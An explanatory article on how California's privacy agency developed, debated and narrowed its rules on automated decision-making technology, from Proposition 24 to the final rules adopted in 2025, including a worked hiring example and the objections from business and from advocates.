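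This reasoning is persuasive on the text, but the Chamber had a fair complaint about the result. It petitioned the state Supreme Court on February 20, arguing that businesses might now get a month or less between new rules and enforcement, according to CalChamber (2024). The agency's rule on leniency only partly addresses this, because it allows leniency but doesn't require it. The court declined to hear the case on April 24, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit to delay implementation of new data privacy regulations*.

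The agency's victory on appeal made little difference to the first package of rules, since Judge Arguelles's order would have let it enforce them from March 29 anyway, seven weeks after the ruling. The decision mattered more for the rules on the three remaining subjects, because the agency no longer had to wait a year after finishing them before enforcing them. The Court of Appeal also left the trial court free to consider ordering the agency to write the remaining rules faster.

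## How did automated decision-making come onto the agenda, and what became of the rules?

Proposition 24 put automated decision-making on the agency's agenda before the agency had a board. One clause required regulations on people's rights to find out about, and opt out of, a business's use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT), including profiling. When someone asks for this information, the business must meaningfully explain the logic of the process and describe its likely outcome for that person. The clause is now section 1798.185(a)(15) of the Civil Code, according to a February 2025 comment letter that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published.

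The clause does not define ADMT, but the statute defines profiling as automated processing of personal information to evaluate things such as someone's work performance, location or movements. At a board meeting on April 4, 2025, Liebert pointed out that Mactaggart and the measure's other drafters had chosen not to use the word "solely", according to a transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025). The European Union's privacy law uses that word, which limits its equivalent right to decisions in which no person plays a meaningful part. California's board had to work out how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being automated, and which decisions were important enough to regulate.

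### Two years of asking for advice

The agency first invited written comments in September 2021. It asked which activities should count as ADMT or profiling, what businesses should have to disclose, and how far the right to opt out should extend.

On March 30, 2022, Urban chaired a day of expert talks on risk assessments and automated decisions. Safiya Noble, an internet scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had worked in advertising for about 15 years, told the board that people had come to rely on search engines for things they once asked librarians and teachers. She said search engines were advertising platforms and gave people a great deal of misinformation, and she worried that the harm fell hardest on groups that already faced discrimination. The other speakers were Gwendal Le Grand of the European Data Protection Board and three law professors, Chris Hoofnagle,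 Andrew Selbst and Margot Kaminski. According to the agency's transcript, Urban also encouraged ordinary consumers to sign up for later sessions, saying that someone who has tried to use their privacy rights has expertise too.

The agency called for comments again in February 2023, this time on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. On December 8, 2023, the board discussed a first draft of the rules on automated decision-making technology, the least advanced of the three sets. De la Torre, who handled the subject with Le in a subcommittee, explained that staff had written the draft to save time and that the subcommittee had not yet adopted it. Urban was not on the subcommittee, according to the agency.

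Philip Laird, the general counsel, recommended sending all three subjects through formal rulemaking as one package. That was efficient, but it let critics cite the cost of the whole package when arguing against the ADMT rules.

### The board divides

The 2023 draft covered software that made decisions or helped a person make them. It also covered some kinds of profiling even when no decision followed. One was profiling for behavioral advertising, which means choosing ads for people based on their past activity. That included a shop using its own customers' data to advertise to them.

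In May 2024 the agency held sessions for interested groups, and Urban opened one in Sacramento. Until then, businesses and their representatives had supplied 90% of the comments on the draft, according to Soltani in LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway to track*.

On November 8, 2024, the board voted 4–1 to start formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart against. At the meeting, which lasted about five and a half hours, Lou Mastria of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, compared the advertising rule to asking a shopkeeper "to not make recommendations to his or her customers" (California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024)). Mactaggart and Jeffrey Worthe, Newsom's other appointee at the time, questioned the draft's breadth and cost. Urban argued that public comment would settle more than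 further redrafting.

Public comment decided much of the outcome, though not in the direction that supporters of the draft wanted. The comment period ran from November 22, 2024 to February 19, 2025, according to Alston & Bird, and brought in more than 1,664 pages of comments. The board had one year from the start of formal rulemaking, until November 2025, to send the rules to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL). If it missed the deadline, it would have to start again.

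### Pressure from the Legislature and the Governor

On the last day for comments, 18 state legislators from both parties wrote to the board. They argued that Proposition 24 gave the agency no authority over artificial intelligence and complained that the package would cost $3.5 billion in its first year and initially eliminate 98,000 jobs (California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025)). The letter's lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025)). The letter is therefore weak evidence of concern separate from the business lobby's, though the legislators may well have agreed with every word.

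A coalition of advocates also wrote to the board. In an April 15 letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), they urged the board to resist pressure and do what voters had directed. LAist counted nearly 30 unions, digital rights groups and privacy groups in the coalition.

About a week later, Newsom told the board that the rules "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs". He added that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. Newsom had appointed Urban and could remove her. But his letter could not have caused the main cuts, because the board had already ordered them on April 4. His earlier influence is harder to rule out, since he wrote that his office had been raising these concerns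 with agency staff for a year.

Le, who had led the drafting, had left the board, and Kemp had replaced Soltani as executive director three days before the April meeting.

### What the board cut in April 2025

Mactaggart opened the April debate by saying he would support removing ADMT from the package entirely for the time being. He thought the draft started from the broadest possible definition, and he warned that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties", according to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*. He also raised a legal objection to his own measure, suggesting that voters might have delegated too much power to the agency because the statute did not define ADMT (Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025)). The board did not vote on his motion because of concerns about legal privilege, but staff agreed to advise on some of the constitutional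 points.

Worthe also thought the draft "went too far in some places", but he was happy with the process. The board had asked for comments, and now it had to respond to them. He preferred to take a small step first and a bigger one later.

Urban replied to Mactaggart that the statute required these regulations, so dropping them would create a new legal risk. She also objected to dwelling on lawsuits in public, which she said amounted to telling companies to "come and sue us" whether or not they had a case. However, she did not defend the whole draft. She thought the agency had authority to regulate a business's advertising to its own customers, but that the board still had to decide how much of that authority to use. All the members agreed to remove behavioral advertising from the draft. Mactaggart apologized for supporting it earlier, saying he had confused it with advertising based on tracking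 people across different companies' websites, which Californians can already refuse.

The harder argument was over work. The draft would have given people rights over "significant decisions", including how software assigned tasks. Mactaggart cited a company that had made 660 million work assignments in California in a year, and said that sending a driver to the nearest job could not be a significant decision. He wanted employment law to deal with the gig economy.

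Urban agreed that this part needed more attention but raised a different case. She had heard from gig workers whom a platform had dropped completely, without notice, and who had no idea what information the decision was based on. She admitted that she had not thought the case through, and that the workers did not even know whether the company had used their personal information. This was her clearest argument for letting people understand automated decisions, since nobody can challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on. She also rejected the claim that discrimination was not a privacy agency's job. She said that using personal information to make decisions that violate civil rights was "very much a privacy issue", and that courts had said so too.

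The board agreed to remove insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods or services" from the list of significant decisions. It asked staff to return with options on work assignments.

### What did Urban mean by "cut to the bone"?

The draft that staff brought back on May 1 went further. It dropped the ADMT duties for profiling workers, students and people in public places, and for using personal information to train ADMT. It also dropped the term "artificial intelligence", but this mattered less than the headlines suggested, because by Urban's account the old draft had used the term in only one place. The change to the definition of ADMT was much more important. The previous definition, quoted in Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week* (2025), included technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". The new one covered only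 technology that replaced or substantially replaced human decision-making.

Lisa Kim, a senior lawyer at the agency, estimated that at most about 10% of the businesses subject to the CCPA would now have to follow the ADMT rules. Urban interrupted to check that she had heard correctly, and later called the number a surprise, though neither good nor bad in itself. Worthe was comfortable with it because the board could add more businesses later.

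LAist reported that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, and that first-year costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million. The 90% figure is right only for the highest of the three coverage levels staff had previously modeled, which were 25%, 50% and 100% of businesses. The reported fall in costs is 83%, which matches Kim's estimate for the ADMT rules alone. She estimated a fall of about 64% for the whole package.

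Urban thanked the staff warmly, then said they had gone further toward businesses than the board had asked. Her main example was the thresholds for automated decision-making technology, which the board "didn't cut" back completely in April. She then said that "we've really cut to the bone", judged against what the statute required and the relative value of the rules to businesses and to Californians. In context, she was referring to the draft as a whole.

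Several minutes later, after a long argument that delaying cybersecurity audits would leave companies and their customers exposed to attacks, she used a similar phrase, saying "these are really pared to the bone". That remark was mainly about audits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) makes the difference clear, but reports that quote only one of the phrases can mislead, whichever one they quote. Urban said she would support sending the draft out for comment, so neither remark was a threat to vote no. She also described the draft as a foundation on which the Legislature was already building.

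She also worried about notices. The new draft expressly let a business put its ADMT notice inside the general notice it gives when collecting data. Urban wanted people to "truly understand" that a business proposed to use the technology, what it was for and what rights they had, and she did not want companies to bury this in text nobody could follow.

The board voted 5–0 to take comments until June 2, about a month after the meeting, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). The comment period was due to open the week after the vote and was longer than the 15 days the law required.

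### The final rules

The board unanimously adopted the package on July 24, 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). The OAL approved it on September 23, more than three years after the statutory deadline, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The ADMT rules apply when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision about someone. These are decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, health care, or work and pay, including independent contracting. The business has three main duties:

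- **Notice:** Before using the technology, it must tell people what the technology does, what kinds of personal information affect the result, and what happens if they opt out. It need not reveal trade secrets.
- **Opt-out:** It must let people refuse, with some exceptions.
- **Access:** If someone asks, it must explain the logic of the technology and how it used the output in that person's case.

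A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must also conduct a risk assessment. It keeps the full report and hands it over only if the agency or the Attorney General asks.

The final rules kept the compliance date that staff had proposed in May, so businesses already using ADMT have until January 1, 2027 to meet these duties. Staff had told the board that it did not have to allow this extra time. The Chamber of Commerce had sued for a year's gap between new rules and their enforcement and lost, but the board gave businesses that year for the ADMT rules. The first cybersecurity audits are due later, between April 2028 and April 2030, depending on a company's revenue.

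### One job application under two sets of rules

Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants, and a recruiter reads the ranking before deciding whom to hire. Under the 2023 draft, the software would have counted as ADMT because it helped the recruiter decide. Applicants would have received a notice, a right to opt out and a right to an explanation, even if the recruiter worked carefully.

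Under the final rules, the software is not ADMT if the recruiter knows how to interpret its ranking, analyzes the ranking along with other relevant information such as the applications, and has the authority to reach a different result. If the recruiter simply hires whoever is at the top, the software is ADMT and the employer must give notice.

Even then, the employer has two ways to avoid offering an opt-out. It can let rejected applicants appeal to a person who meets the same three conditions. Or it can use the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, provided the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

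| Situation | Notice | Opt-out | Human appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft, any recruiter who uses the ranking | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Final rules, recruiter reviews properly | No | No | No |
| Final rules, recruiter follows the ranking, no exception | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Final rules, employer uses the appeal exception | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final rules, employer uses the hiring exception | Yes | No | Not required |

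In May, Mactaggart objected to the hiring exception's condition on discrimination. He argued that a small business could not "ensure" that off-the-shelf software was fair, and that a gig company might have to collect data on its workers' race to check, which would be an odd thing for a privacy agency to cause. Worthe replied that a company that just sends the closest car does not need to know anyone's race. Laird added that the condition binds only businesses that choose to use the exception. Urban said, "You don't get to discriminate, even if you're a small business." Mactaggart had a point, because a company often needs data on race to discover that its software is biased. But an employer that cannot check its software can offer an opt-out or an appeal instead.

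### Objections from both sides

The Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that have to pay for compliance, objected mainly to cost and overreach in the letter it drafted for legislators. The $3.5 billion figure was for the whole package, including cybersecurity audits that the statute separately requires. If LAist's $834 million is the ADMT share, as the percentages suggest, automated decisions accounted for less than a quarter of the total, even before the cuts. On overreach, the Chamber was right that Proposition 24 does not mention artificial intelligence, but the proposition does mention ADMT, and a rule about hiring software has to cover AI when employers use AI to hire. The objection was stronger against the advertising rule, which would have reached far beyond important decisions about people's lives, and the board removed that rule.

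Advocates for consumers and workers thought the board had conceded too much. Swati Chintala of TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and workers' rights, warned in May that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by claiming that its software did not substantially replace human decisions. The nonprofit Consumer Watchdog complained that workers had lost the right to opt out of profiling by AI and that the public would not see companies' risk assessments. EPIC, which had pressed for the earlier, stronger drafts, accused the Governor and the agency of cowering before large technology companies.

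The agency's best reply to Chintala is its test for the human reviewer. An employer cannot escape the rules just by having someone click "approve", and one that gives a competent recruiter time and authority to disagree with the software has done much of what advocates wanted. But compliance is hard to check, because the employer judges for itself whether its recruiter meets the test, and an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved, or to complain. The agency can investigate, but it has a few dozen staff to oversee thousands of businesses. Nonnecke raised a similar concern about risk assessments in May, fearing that companies would be "writing the exam by which they're graded". Neelofer Shaikh, an agency lawyer, replied that an executive must vouch for the information a company submits and that the agency can demand the full assessments.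 Neither safeguard helps much with an employer that has wrongly decided its software is not ADMT.
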